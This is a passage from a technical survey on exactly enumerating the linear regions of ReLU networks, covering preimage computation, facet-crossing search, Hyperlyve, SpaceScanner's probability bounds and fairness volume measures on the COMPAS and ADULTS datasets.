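Forets and Schilling trace the idea to older work on extracting rules from networks. They also simplify the case where every unit in a layer is off. The layer's output is then a single point, so they test that point instead of doing a longer calculation that produces redundant inequalities.

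A backward search starts from the unsafe outputs and finds the inputs that produce them, wherever they lie in the input space. Forets and Schilling trained a network with one input and two hidden layers of three units to approximate x²/20 for x between −20 and 20. They then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, and found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. These lie far outside the training range and about 146 apart. In one dimension volume is length, so the preimage has volume 6.55, compared with about 2.2 for the true parabola.

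### What exact preimages cost

The drawback is that the program takes each backward step before it has determined which pre-activations the inputs can produce. If two inputs feed a layer of 20 units, the pre-activations lie in a plane in 20-dimensional space. The plane passes through few of the 2²⁰ on-off combinations, but the backward step processes them all. Forets and Schilling give an upper bound of about 2ᵏⁿ polyhedra for k layers of n units. In their experiments with wide layers, where going through every combination was infeasible, most of the sets they tried were empty.

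Matoba and Fleuret demonstrated their method on a small aircraft network. It takes the two horizontal distances to the intruder and the angle between the aircraft, and chooses among five advisories. One hidden layer of 24 units could reach over 97% accuracy, but to make computation easier they used 16 units, which gave about 96%. They fixed the angle and plotted the exact preimage of each advisory in the plane of the two distances.

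Zhang and colleagues timed the exact method on their car-parking network and on nine networks from VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system. They compared it with their own approximations, which either lie inside the preimage or enclose it. The table gives averages.

| | Exact preimage | Approximation from inside | Approximation from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking: polytopes | 13 | 4 | 4 |
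| Parking: time (seconds) | 3,175 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Parking: volume relative to exact | 100% | 94.5% | 108.1% |
| VCAS: polytopes | 131 | 15 | 1 |
| VCAS: time (seconds) | 6,363 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| VCAS: volume relative to exact | 100% | 90.8% | 104.1% |

The inner approximations stop once they reach 90% of the exact volume, and the outer ones stop once they come down to 110%, so both can get closer than these percentages.

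The exact method's running time depends little on the number of polytopes in the preimage. The preimages of the four parking lots consist of 7, 10, 15 and 20 polytopes, but each took between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds. The number of units matters much more. The parking network has 20 hidden units, which give about 1.05 million conceivable patterns. The VCAS networks have 21 units, so they have twice as many patterns, and they take twice as long. Both cases take about 3 milliseconds per pattern, which suggests that the program goes through every pattern and spends nearly all its time on empty ones. For comparison, the 20-unit network of Xu and colleagues from the first section has only 91 regions in its input square.

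At that rate, one layer of 64 units would take almost two billion years. Zhang and colleagues report that the exact method cannot handle their larger controllers, which have two layers of 64 or 256 units.

### Crossing facets

Xu and colleagues avoid most empty patterns by starting from a concrete input. Running the network on this input gives a pattern whose region cannot be empty. For a network with one hidden layer, the search then goes as follows:

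1. Put the starting pattern in a queue.
2. Take the next pattern from the queue and flip its units one at a time, from on to off or from off to on.
3. For each resulting pattern that the search has not tried before, use a linear program to check whether any input satisfies its inequalities.
4. Add the feasible patterns to the queue, and return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

Flipping a unit reverses one inequality. If that inequality forms a facet of the region, the flipped pattern describes the neighbour on the other side. If the hyperplane lies outside the region, the inequality is redundant and the flipped pattern is empty. The search therefore solves at most one linear program per unit for each region it finds. For the network with 91 regions and 20 units, that is at most 1,820 linear programs, compared with more than a million possible patterns.

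In the two-input example, a search from the input (0.2, 0.6) starts in the left-hand triangle of the square, where both units are off. Flipping h₁ leads to the top triangle, and flipping h₂ leads to the bottom one. From the top triangle, flipping h₂ leads to the right-hand triangle, where both units are on. Every other flip gives a pattern already tried, so the search ends with four regions after three linear programs. Adding the constraint y ≥ 0.5 to each region then gives the same violating areas as before.

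The search must also pass through safe regions, because violations may occur in separate places and a search that entered only regions containing violations could miss some. In the parabola network, a facet search that started in one of the two violating intervals would have to cross every region between them to find the other.

To show that the search finds every non-empty region, Xu and colleagues take two non-empty regions whose patterns differ in K units. If flipping each of those units on its own in the first region's pattern gave an empty region, all K of their inequalities would be redundant, and the inequalities that both regions share would be enough to define the first region. The first region would then contain the second, which is impossible because the second lies on the other side of K hyperplanes. So at least one flip leads to a non-empty region whose pattern is one unit closer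 to the second region's. Repeating the argument connects any two non-empty regions. The proof also works inside any convex input set.

Restricting the search to an input box saves more work. Xu and colleagues first solve two linear programs per hyperplane to check whether it cuts the box, then flip only the units whose hyperplanes do.

In a deep network, crossing a first-layer hyperplane changes the coefficients of every later layer, so the new region's inequalities differ from the old ones in more than one sign. Xu and colleagues therefore search layer by layer. They find all regions of the first layer, then search inside each for the regions that the second layer creates, and so on. Within one parent region, the next layer's boundaries are hyperplanes and the parent is convex, so the proof for a single layer applies again.

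Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), Vincent and Schwager's method, instead moves directly between the final regions. It can do this because a ReLU network is continuous. At a typical point on a facet, only one unit has a pre-activation of zero, and the others keep their signs just across the facet. RPM can therefore flip that unit to get the neighbour's activation pattern, then recompute the coefficients from it. If several units have zero pre-activation along the whole facet, RPM may have to flip more than one.

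Xu and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu networks and on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. Their program stops at the first violation, so its counts don't indicate how many regions a volume sum would need. For properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu, it identified each violating network after visiting one region, while for property 2 it had identified most of the violating networks after 10,000 regions. When they let each pixel of a digit change by up to 0.05, the program visited more than 10,000 regions for some images before it found a misclassification.

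### Building the tree in parallel

A network's regions form a tree, in which each region of one layer contains its child regions in the next. DISCO, by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, builds a finer tree by branching on one unit at a time. It branches the same way as star-set splitting, but uses one or two feasibility checks to determine which states each unit can take, instead of computing the unit's range. When both "on" and "off" are feasible, it sends one of the two branches to a new process.

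*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines the layered tree with facet crossing. The goal is to prove that controlled systems settle at an equilibrium, using a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function (a function that decreases along every path of the system). The proof checks each linear region separately, so it requires each region's inequalities and vertices.

Hyperlyve crosses facets to find the regions of the first layer. It passes each region to a worker process as soon as it finds it. The worker computes the second layer's coefficients in that region and searches for child regions only inside it. The workers repeat this for each layer down to the last hidden layer. Since parent regions never overlap, no two workers can find the same child region, and they don't need a shared record of visited patterns.

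For each new pattern, Hyperlyve solves one linear program to find the centre and radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region. It discards the region if the radius is at most a small tolerance ε. Otherwise, it passes the centre and the inequalities to Qhull, a convex hull program, which returns the region's facets and vertices. Because Hyperlyve crosses only real facets, it rarely tries an empty pattern, and the number of linear programs at each layer is close to the number of regions. Yarbrough and colleagues cite a result that regions of a hyperplane arrangement with p inputs have at most 2p facets on average. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so the average is at most ten facets per region, compared with 50 units to test in each layer.

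One line of their printed pseudocode builds the new region from the old region's facets, with the crossed one reversed, but the new region may also need inequalities that were redundant in the old one. In the two-input example, x₂ ≤ 1 is redundant for the left-hand triangle but bounds the top one, so following the line literally would give the top region infinite area. An implementation should instead start from the full list of inequalities.

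Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, another enumeration tool, on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM (seconds) | Relucent (seconds) | Hyperlyve (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 5 × 128 | 236 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 4 × 256, 2 × 16, 1 × 8 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 77.6 |
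| Lorenz Lyapunov | 3 | 2 × 24 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 3 × 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 Lyapunov | 6 | 3 × 8 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940.2 |

The advertised speed-up of more than 150 times is relative to Relucent on ACAS Xu, and the speed-up over RPM on the same network is 44 times. On the three networks with fewer than 1,000 regions, one of the older tools was faster. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute RPM's wrong results to the many hyperplanes that meet at the origin in Lyapunov networks, an arrangement that is uncommon in ordinary trained networks.

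Hyperlyve's developers know of no other tool that returns exact inequalities for every region, but a star set's predicate also gives these inequalities. The star-set tool nnenum followed about twelve times as many paths through an ACAS Xu network in about twice the time, so Hyperlyve is not clearly faster than star-set enumeration. Hyperlyve does more work per region, though, because it computes facets and vertices and nnenum doesn't.

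The last two rows cover the same control tasks and layer sizes as two of the controllers that the backward method for exact preimages could not handle. The input boxes may differ, but RPM listed all 734 regions of the LunarLander network in the box that Hyperlyve used in under four seconds. Exact enumeration was therefore feasible for a network of this size, and the backward search failed because of the empty patterns.

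Yarbrough and colleagues prove that Hyperlyve finds every region. The regions fill the input set without gaps, so if any were missing, one of them would share a facet with a region already found, and the search would have crossed that facet. Two units with the same hyperplane could break this argument, because flipping only one of them leads to a set with zero volume. Hyperlyve therefore flips such units together. Xu and colleagues' version instead passes through that zero-volume set, which doesn't change the total volume.

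The proof does not account for the tolerance ε, however. Suppose two nearly parallel hyperplanes divide a parent region into a left part, a strip narrower than 2ε and a right part. A search that starts on the left reaches the strip, discards it and never reaches the right part, so the lost volume could be far larger than that of the strip. Such a loss is less likely in the first layer, where Hyperlyve starts from sample points spread over the input set.

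### From a list of regions to a volume

Most of this work lists the polytopes without computing their volumes. Matoba and Fleuret plot their preimages without measuring them, and report volume fractions only for a grid over all three inputs, to show how imprecise grids are. With 40 steps per input, at least 5.1% of the volume lies in cells that contain more than one advisory, and with 200 steps it is still 1.0%. Forets and Schilling return intervals and polyhedra, and Xu and colleagues return verdicts and counterexamples. Hyperlyve's stability tests use inequalities and vertices but not volumes.

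Zhang and colleagues measured volume only for the polytopes in their approximations. Even when they had the exact preimage, they estimated its volume from random inputs instead of adding up the volumes of its polytopes. The percentages in the comparison above therefore include sampling error.

A backward search already includes the unsafe set's inequalities in each polytope, so the only remaining steps are to intersect each polytope with the input box and compute its volume. A facet search also lists safe regions, but checking the vertices makes regions easy to sort. The network is affine on each region, so if the unsafe set is a polytope and all of a region's vertices have unsafe outputs, the whole region is violating. If all the vertices fail the same inequality of the unsafe set, the region contains no violations. Only the remaining regions need to be intersected with the unsafe set before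 a program measures their volumes.

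## SpaceScanner and bounds from the paths explored so far

A program that adds up violating regions normally has to list every region before it can report a total. SpaceScanner, which Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, reports lower and upper bounds on a probability from the regions it has found so far. The bounds are sound, meaning they are guaranteed to enclose the true value, and they move closer together as the tool explores more regions.

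### From program paths to activation patterns

SpaceScanner adapts symbolic execution, a technique for analysing ordinary software. Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of numbers. At each if-statement, it follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. The conditions recorded along a path form its path condition, which an input must satisfy to follow that path. A constraint solver discards paths whose conditions contradict one another.

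Path conditions can also be used to calculate the probability that a program fails. *Symbolic Execution and Probabilistic Reasoning*, by Pasareanu, one of SpaceScanner's developers, gives the example of a program with two whole-number inputs, a pressure and a spin speed, each with 100 possible values. The program fails only when the pressure is above 80 and the speed is above 70. That path condition holds for 20 × 30 = 600 of the 10,000 possible inputs, so the program fails with probability 6% if all inputs are equally likely.

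When a program has too many paths to follow to the end, the analysis stops at a fixed depth and leaves "grey" paths, whose outcome is unknown. The probabilities of the success, failure and grey paths add up to 1, so the true failure probability is at least the probability of the failure paths and at most that of the failure and grey paths combined. Păsăreanu defines the confidence of the analysis as one minus the probability of the grey paths. Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser had already extracted success and failure paths from source code to predict a program's reliability in *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder* (2013).

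A ReLU unit behaves like an if-statement, with one branch for "on" and one for "off". *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to translate ReLU networks into ordinary programs. Each path through the translated program corresponds to an activation pattern, and its path condition is the list of inequalities that defines that pattern's linear region.

Following every path is rarely practical. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that ReLU networks have far too many paths for symbolic execution to cover, and generates test inputs by using concrete runs to choose which paths to analyse. "Concolic" combines the words "concrete" and "symbolic". SpaceScanner is also concolic, but it measures the probability of each path.

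### Collecting regions from concrete inputs

Converse and colleagues collect the constraints that correspond to the network's response to a concrete input, and reject inputs whose response they have seen before. For a ReLU network, the procedure amounts to this:

1. Run the network on an input and record the activation pattern.
2. If the pattern is already on the list, reject the input and try another.
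3. Otherwise, add the pattern to the list, write down the inequalities of its region, and measure the region's violating and safe parts.
4. Update the two limits. Return to step 1 unless they are close enough together.

Every pattern on the list comes from an actual input, so the search never tries a pattern whose region is empty. Unlike the star-set and facet-crossing methods, it also finds regions without solving linear programs.

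Rejecting an input from a region already measured takes little work. The activation pattern identifies the region, so the program can look up the pattern in its list without testing the input against any stored inequalities. For an ACAS Xu network, running the input takes about 13,000 multiplications, and the pattern fits in 300 bits. Rejection is also necessary for correctness, because measuring a region twice would count its violating mass twice, and the lower bound could then exceed the true probability.

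### Two limits from a partial list

Let V be the total mass of the violating parts found so far, and S the total mass of the safe parts. The violation probability p then satisfies

V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S

The lower limit holds because the explored violating inputs are a subset of all violating inputs. The upper limit holds because it excludes only the explored safe inputs, so it allows for every unexplored input violating the specification. The gap between the limits is 1 − S − V, the unexplored mass.

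Boetius and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are sound for an algorithm that divides the input space into boxes. Their proof requires only that the pieces don't overlap and that the algorithm classifies each settled piece correctly, so it also works for polytopes. The bounds hold with certainty however the program chooses its inputs, even at random. The choice affects only how quickly the bounds approach each other.

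In the two-input example, whose four regions have area 0.25 each and whose true violation fraction is 0.3125, a run might go like this:

| Input | Units on | V | S | Limits on the violation fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | both | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 to 0.9375 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | both (rejected) | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 to 0.9375 |
| (0.2, 0.6) | neither | 0.1875 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 to 0.6875 |
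| (0.5, 0.9) | h₁ only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | h₂ only | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.3125 exactly |

After two of the four regions have been explored, the violation fraction must lie between 18.75% and 68.75%. If the first two regions had been those with only one unit on, the bounds would have been 12.5% and 62.5%. The bounds are 50 percentage points apart in both cases because half the square is unexplored.

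Even wide limits can show whether a requirement holds. The first region alone refutes a requirement that at most 10% of inputs violate the specification, and after the third region, a requirement of at most 50% is certain to hold. An ordinary enumeration that ran out of time at that point would have only a lower limit, unless it had also measured the safe regions.

Bounds on several probabilities can be combined. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision. Boetius and colleagues express it as a ratio of the two rates that must be at least some threshold, often 0.8. Suppose a partial enumeration puts the disadvantaged group's rate between 40% and 45%, and the advantaged group's between 48% and 52%. The ratio then lies between 0.40/0.52, about 0.77, and 0.45/0.48, about 0.94, so the classifier could still pass or fail at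 a threshold of 0.8. If more exploration narrows the ranges to 42–43% and 49–50%, the ratio is at least 0.84 and the classifier passes.

### Measuring the explored regions

Program analysis researchers call the measuring step "solution space quantification". Borges, Filieri and colleagues (2014) note in *Compositional solution space quantification for probabilistic software analysis* that precise quantification is usually limited to linear constraints. A ReLU network with a linear specification meets this requirement, because its path conditions are also linear. If the inputs are integers from a finite range, quantification means counting solutions, and Pasareanu lists LattE and Barvinok as programs that do this. If the inputs are continuous and uniformly distributed, it means computing the volumes of polytopes.

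Converse and colleagues say their quantification procedure produces sound intervals that can be made arbitrarily tight. The final limits are sound only if the volumes are exact or have guaranteed limits of their own. In the second case, the program should add the smallest possible value of each violating mass to V and the smallest possible value of each safe mass to S. With volumes guaranteed to within 1%, the limits after two regions of the example would widen slightly, from 0.1875 and 0.6875 to about 0.1856 and 0.6906. Random estimates of the volumes would not be enough, because even if each were within its stated error with 99.9% confidence, about ten out of 10,000 would be expected to fall outside it.

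Partial enumeration also has to measure entirely safe regions, which a complete sum can skip, because the safe mass lowers the upper limit. In the example, the region with both units off contains no violations, but measuring it lowers the upper limit by 0.25. When a region is partly unsafe, its safe part may not be convex. The program can then subtract the volume of the violating part from the volume of the whole region. Both are polytopes if the unsafe set is one.

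For inputs that aren't uniform, Pasareanu describes usage profiles, which divide the input space into scenarios and give each a probability. Within a scenario, one can treat the inputs as uniform and multiply the violating share of the volume by the scenario's probability. This reduces the problem to volumes again but replaces the actual distribution with a step function. Under the density 2x₁ from the first section, the example's violation probability is 52.1%. Two scenarios split at x₁ = 0.5 give 46.9%, and four vertical strips of equal width give 51.6%. Sound limits on the volumes do not cover the error from this approximation, so a coarse profile can give an interval that excludes the probability under the original distribution.

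### The ACAS Xu robustness study

Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues (2020) first presented the technique in a four-page paper, *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks*, which applied it to ACAS Xu as a case study. The longer paper adds the SpaceScanner implementation and analyses fairness, robustness and sensitivity.

The robustness experiment uses ACAS Xu network 1_1. Boetius and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, describe its setup. There are 25 reference inputs, five for each of the five advisories. Around each one, the distance and the angle to the other aircraft may change by up to 5% of their full range, or about 3,000 feet and 18 degrees. The other three network inputs stay fixed. The task is to bound the probability of each advisory under these changes for each reference input, which makes 125 problems.

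SpaceScanner took 33 minutes per problem on average, or about 69 hours for all 125 if run one after another. A later method that divides the input space into boxes took 21 seconds per problem on weaker hardware, though with different, randomly chosen reference inputs.

The 33 minutes were for a geometrically easy case. With only two inputs varying, every linear region is a convex polygon, and a short sum over its corners gives its area. The network still has 300 units that can cut the plane, but we can infer little from this time about how long SpaceScanner would take on the five-dimensional box of property 2, where there can be many more regions and each volume takes more work to compute. The time also doesn't seem to reflect a basic limit on listing regions. Hyperlyve took only eight seconds to list the regions of an ACAS Xu network with all five inputs varying, although it used 64 cores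 and computed no volumes.

One exploration can in principle give bounds for all five advisories. Within a linear region, the inputs for which a given advisory has the lowest score satisfy four more linear inequalities. The region therefore splits into at most five polytopes, which overlap only at ties. Measuring these polytopes gives a lower limit for each advisory, and adding the unexplored mass gives the upper limit, so all five intervals have the same width. This also avoids the union that arises when "unsafe" means any advisory other than the original one.

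One can also use a list of regions to measure sensitivity. The network is affine on each region, so each output changes at a constant rate with each input there, and one can add up the mass of the regions where that rate is large. In the two-input example, changing x₂ slightly has no effect on the output in two of the four regions, which together make up half the square.

### Large regions early, small regions late

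A program that draws its inputs at random from the input distribution tends to find the regions with the most probability mass first. It finds a region of mass m within n draws with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. This takes 1/m draws on average, which is ten draws for a region with a tenth of the mass and a million for one with a millionth.

After n draws, the expected gap between the limits is the sum of m(1 − m)ⁿ over all regions. Suppose 100 large regions share 90% of the mass equally, and 10,000 small ones share the other 10%. The formula then gives:

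| Draws | Regions found | Gap between the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 70 | 46% |
| 1,000 | about 200 | 9.9% |
| 10,000 | about 1,050 | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | about 6,400 | 3.7% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly all 10,100 | under 0.001% |

The first thousand draws find nearly all the large regions. The next nine thousand reduce the gap by less than one percentage point, even though they find over 800 new regions, each of which the program has to measure. By 100,000 draws, the program has rejected about 94% of its inputs, so it needs to reject inputs quickly.

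The small regions matter most when violations are rare. Converse and colleagues object that purely statistical methods may underestimate the impact of unlikely inputs that lead to bad behaviour. If all the violations lie in one region with a mass of 0.001%, a sample of 1,000 inputs misses it 99% of the time. SpaceScanner would probably miss it too if it drew the same inputs, and its lower limit would stay at zero. But its upper limit would still include the region's mass as part of the unexplored total.

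Calculating bounds this way also makes it hard to prove that violations are very rare. To prove an upper limit of one in a million, the analysis must explore safe regions that hold at least 99.9999% of the probability mass. Analyses of ordinary software can reach this level when a program has few enough paths. Pasareanu reports that an analysis of 3,754 paths in NASA software that decides when to abort a mission took 20.5 seconds and put the probability of no abort above 0.9999999. A network whose last 0.0001% of mass is spread over many thousands of regions would take far longer to analyze.

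In *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Downing (2023) also describes symbolic methods as reasonably precise but hard to scale, while sampling scales well but struggles to distinguish a fully robust network from an almost fully robust one. Downing built a symbolic tool for quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers, and tested it on networks with 20 to 70 hidden units, with a ten-minute limit per test. Downing compared it with running distinct inputs through the same network one by one for as long as the symbolic analysis had taken. Checking every input this way would have taken 5.42 hours. The symbolic tool did better in over half the cases, either by giving an exact count or by finding more misclassified inputs.

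To scale further, Downing proposes estimating the mass of each path from the range of each unit's pre-activation. If the range is −1 to 2, assuming a uniform distribution gives a one-third chance that the unit is off. At the end of each path, the share of the output range that is correct is used to estimate the share of inputs that are correct. This avoids measuring the input polytopes but no longer gives sound bounds. In the two-input example, the uniform version gives every region its correct mass of 0.25 but estimates the violation fraction as 43.75% instead of 31.25%. The estimate is too high because it treats outputs as uniform when only one unit is on. In those regions, only a quarter of the inputs are unsafe, although half the output range is.

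Another way to reach the small regions is facet crossing, which can find a tiny neighbour of a known region without waiting for a random input to land in it. The formula for the limits works with any method that finishes regions one at a time, including depth-first star-set search. Random inputs would be a good start, since they quickly find the regions that narrow the gap most. A program could then switch to crossing facets once it rejects most of its draws.

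The rejection rate is also a useful check on the volumes, because the chance that a fresh random input lands in a known region equals the explored mass. If the program rejects 95% of new draws but its measured regions add up to 80%, some of the volumes are probably wrong.

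## Fairness classifiers whose regions were measured with Qhull

In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers with an input for a protected attribute such as race or sex. Their fairness specification is that changing only this input should not change the decision. They listed the polytopes of inputs that the network accepts for each of two groups, then used the convex hull program Qhull to measure the volume of the regions where the groups' decisions differ.

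Removing the protected input would satisfy this specification, but the classifier could still be unfair in another sense because other inputs, such as a zip code, can reveal a person's race. The study therefore also measures how differently a single rule affects the two groups.

### The polytopes where decisions differ

The method finds the inputs accepted for group A by fixing the protected input at A's value and running a star-set analysis over the remaining inputs. The accepted parts of the linear regions are polytopes A₁ to A_N, which together form the acceptance region ρ(A). Repeating the analysis with the protected input fixed at B's value gives the polytopes B₁ to B_M that form ρ(B).

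The next step is to intersect every Aᵢ with every Bⱼ. Joining their two lists of inequalities describes the intersection, and a linear program checks whether it is empty. The intersections don't overlap, apart from shared boundaries, so their volumes add. Subtracting their total from the volume of ρ(A) gives the volume on which the network accepts only group A:

vol(ρ(A) \ ρ(B)) = sum of vol Aᵢ − sum of vol(Aᵢ ∩ Bⱼ) over all pairs

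We can add a protected input s to the two-unit example, with s = 0 for group A and s = 1 for group B:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 0.25s), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − s), accept if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5

For group A, this is the original network, so ρ(A) consists of the same three polytopes as before. For group B, h₂ is zero throughout the square, and the network accepts when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.25. That region is a single triangle of area 0.28125.

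| Group A's polytope | Area | Area inside group B's triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Top triangle (h₁ only) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Bottom triangle (h₂ only) | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Trapezoid (both units) | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |

The network accepts only group A on an area of 0.3125 − 0.1875 = 0.125, and only group B on an area of 0.28125 − 0.1875 = 0.09375.

The method of Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues uses star-set analysis, which requires the network's weights, so their claim that it needs only black-box access to the model can't be right. The method does work without training or test data, which companies often keep private.

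### Three measures of unfairness

The volumetric symmetric difference (VSD) is the total volume on which the decisions differ:

VSD = vol(ρ(A) \ ρ(B)) + vol(ρ(B) \ ρ(A))

The violation fraction of the specification is the total volume of the violating regions divided by the volume of the input set. In the example, it is 0.125 + 0.09375 = 0.21875.

The weighted symmetric difference (WSD) takes account of where people's inputs actually lie. Let p_A and p_B be the densities of the remaining inputs in each group. Then

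Advantage(A, B) = ∫ p_A dx over ρ(A) − ∫ p_A dx over ρ(A) ∩ ρ(B)

WSD = Advantage(A, B) + Advantage(B, A)

Advantage(A, B) is the share of group A's members whom the network accepts but would reject if they belonged to group B. If group A's inputs are uniform and group B's have density 2x₁, the two advantages in the example are 0.125 and 0.104, and the WSD is 0.229.

The WSD leaves out people whom the network rejects but would accept in the other group. It also adds shares of two different populations, so it can be as high as 2. Integrating one group's density over both parts of the symmetric difference gives the share of that group affected in either direction, which in the example is 21.9% for group A and 30.7% for group B.

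Net preference (NP) applies one group's acceptance rule to both groups:

Preference(A, B) = ∫ p_A dx over ρ(A) − ∫ p_B dx over ρ(A)

NP = the larger of |Preference(A, B)| and |Preference(B, A)|

In the example, group A's rule accepts 31.3% of group A and 52.1% of group B, while group B's rule accepts 28.1% of group A and 42.2% of group B. NP is the larger of the two differences, 0.208, which comes from group A's rule. The VSD and WSD correspond to the legal idea of disparate treatment, where the rule itself depends on the group, while NP corresponds to disparate impact, where one rule affects the groups differently.

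These formulas follow the paper's verbal definitions, which don't match its printed formulas. The printed Advantage uses the other group's density in the second integral. This can make an advantage negative, but the errors cancel in the sum, so the WSD is unaffected. The printed Preference uses the other group's acceptance region in the second integral. Both preferences would then always have the same size, so there would be no reason to take the larger one. The verbal definition is therefore probably the intended one.

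### Finding vertices and volumes

Qhull computes the volume of the convex hull of a set of points, so the program first needs the polytope's vertices. It can find them from the inequalities with another convex hull:

1. Choose a point inside the polytope and make it the origin. Every inequality then has the form a·u ≤ b with b > 0.
2. Replace each inequality by the point a/b. These are the dual points.
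3. Compute the convex hull of the dual points. Each facet lies in a hyperplane that can be written c·p = 1, and c is a vertex of the original polytope.
4. Move the vertices back to the original coordinates, compute their convex hull and read off its volume.

For example, with (0.75, 0.75) as the interior point of group B's triangle, the inequalities x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.25 become the dual points (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4). The line through the first two is 0.25p₁ + 0.25p₂ = 1, so one vertex is offset from the interior point by (0.25, 0.25), at (1, 1). The other two lines give the vertices (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). The redundant inequality x₁ ≥ 0 becomes (−1.33, 0), which lies inside the dual triangle, so it has no effect.

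Qhull's *qhalf* program finds vertices this way, and its manual recommends using linear programming to find an interior point if none is known. Because *qhalf* disables Qhull's volume option, step 4 computes a second hull. The volume is only approximate if Qhull has merged facets to handle rounding error.

### A grid for uneven densities

Volumes are enough for the VSD, but the WSD and NP require integrals of a density. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues found direct integration too slow once there were more than two dimensions. They instead divided the input space into an evenly spaced grid, cut each polytope along the cell boundaries, and multiplied the volume of each piece by the density at that cell:

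∫ p dx over P ≈ sum over cells of p(cell) × vol(P ∩ cell)

They describe the result as a large speed-up for a small loss of precision but give no figures for either.

The last section's calculation with four vertical strips used this kind of grid, and its result for density 2x₁ was about half a percentage point too low. Using the lowest and highest density in each cell could give sound bounds from the same volumes. With four strips, the bounds would be 43.8% and 59.4%, and more strips would narrow them. The published method uses one density value per cell, so its WSD and NP are approximations even if every volume is exact.

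The densities are also estimates, made from the same datasets the study used for training. The paper says its appendix explains the estimation, but the appendix doesn't cover it.

### Small networks for risk scores and incomes

The study describes three datasets, COMPAS, ADULTS and HEALTH, but reports results only for the first two. COMPAS covers 2,363 criminal defendants, and the networks predict whether a defendant's risk score is above 5. ADULTS covers 43,031 people, and the networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Race is the protected attribute in both, with the values White and African American. COMPAS has two continuous inputs, ADULTS has three, and HEALTH has 11.

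Each network has three or four hidden layers of eight ReLU units, so 24 or 32 units in total. For each dataset and network size, the researchers made four runs, and in each run they trained a network in four ways:

- ordinary training on the original data
- training after randomly shuffling race among the people in the training set
- repeated training, each time removing people whose decision changed when their race was flipped
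- repeated training, each time adding copies of those people with race flipped and the correct label unchanged

The table averages the published results over both network sizes. AUC, the accuracy measure, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

| Dataset | Training | VSD | WSD | NP | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.089 | 0.165 | 0.388 | 0.808 |
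| COMPAS | Race shuffled | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.213 | 0.803 |
| COMPAS | People removed | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.312 | 0.808 |
| COMPAS | Copies added | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.093 | 0.806 |
| ADULTS | Ordinary | 0.330 | 0.051 | 0.149 | 0.835 |
| ADULTS | Race shuffled | 0.197 | 0.021 | 0.115 | 0.834 |
| ADULTS | People removed | 0.185 | 0.024 | 0.089 | 0.833 |
| ADULTS | Copies added | 0.132 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.830 |

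The NP averages here come from the individual runs. The paper's NP averages for the last two training methods are wrong because they repeat the WSD averages.

According to the abstract, the fairness training reduced unfairness by 65.4% on average (65.1% in a table caption), while AUC fell by less than 1%. The abstract doesn't name the measure of unfairness, but it is probably the WSD, which fell by about 66% when averaged over all runs and all three methods. Shuffling race and adding copies each reduced the WSD by nearly 80%, while removing people reduced it by 40%.

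Of the two better methods, shuffling left more than half of the original NP on COMPAS, while adding copies left about a quarter. Shuffling trains the network to ignore race itself, but the network can still rely on inputs that correlate with race.

### Whether volume can stand in for probability

The VSD would be useful when nobody knows the input distribution. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues consider it a suitable proxy for the WSD because the network with the lowest WSD also had the lowest VSD in 11 of the 16 runs. This happened in seven of the eight runs on COMPAS but only four of the eight on ADULTS, where choosing one of the four networks at random would match in two of eight runs on average.

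The VSD is also a poor guide to how many people are affected by unequal treatment. After ordinary training, the average VSD is nearly four times as high on ADULTS as on COMPAS, while the average WSD is less than a third as high. Much of the volume where the ADULTS networks treat the groups differently must therefore contain few people. The VSD may help to choose between networks trained on the same data, but these results don't support using it to compare classifiers for different tasks.

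A short workshop version (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents only the ADULTS results but repeats the figures of 65.4% and 11 out of 16. The 11 out of 16 must cover both datasets, since only eight runs used ADULTS.

### Why eleven inputs are too many

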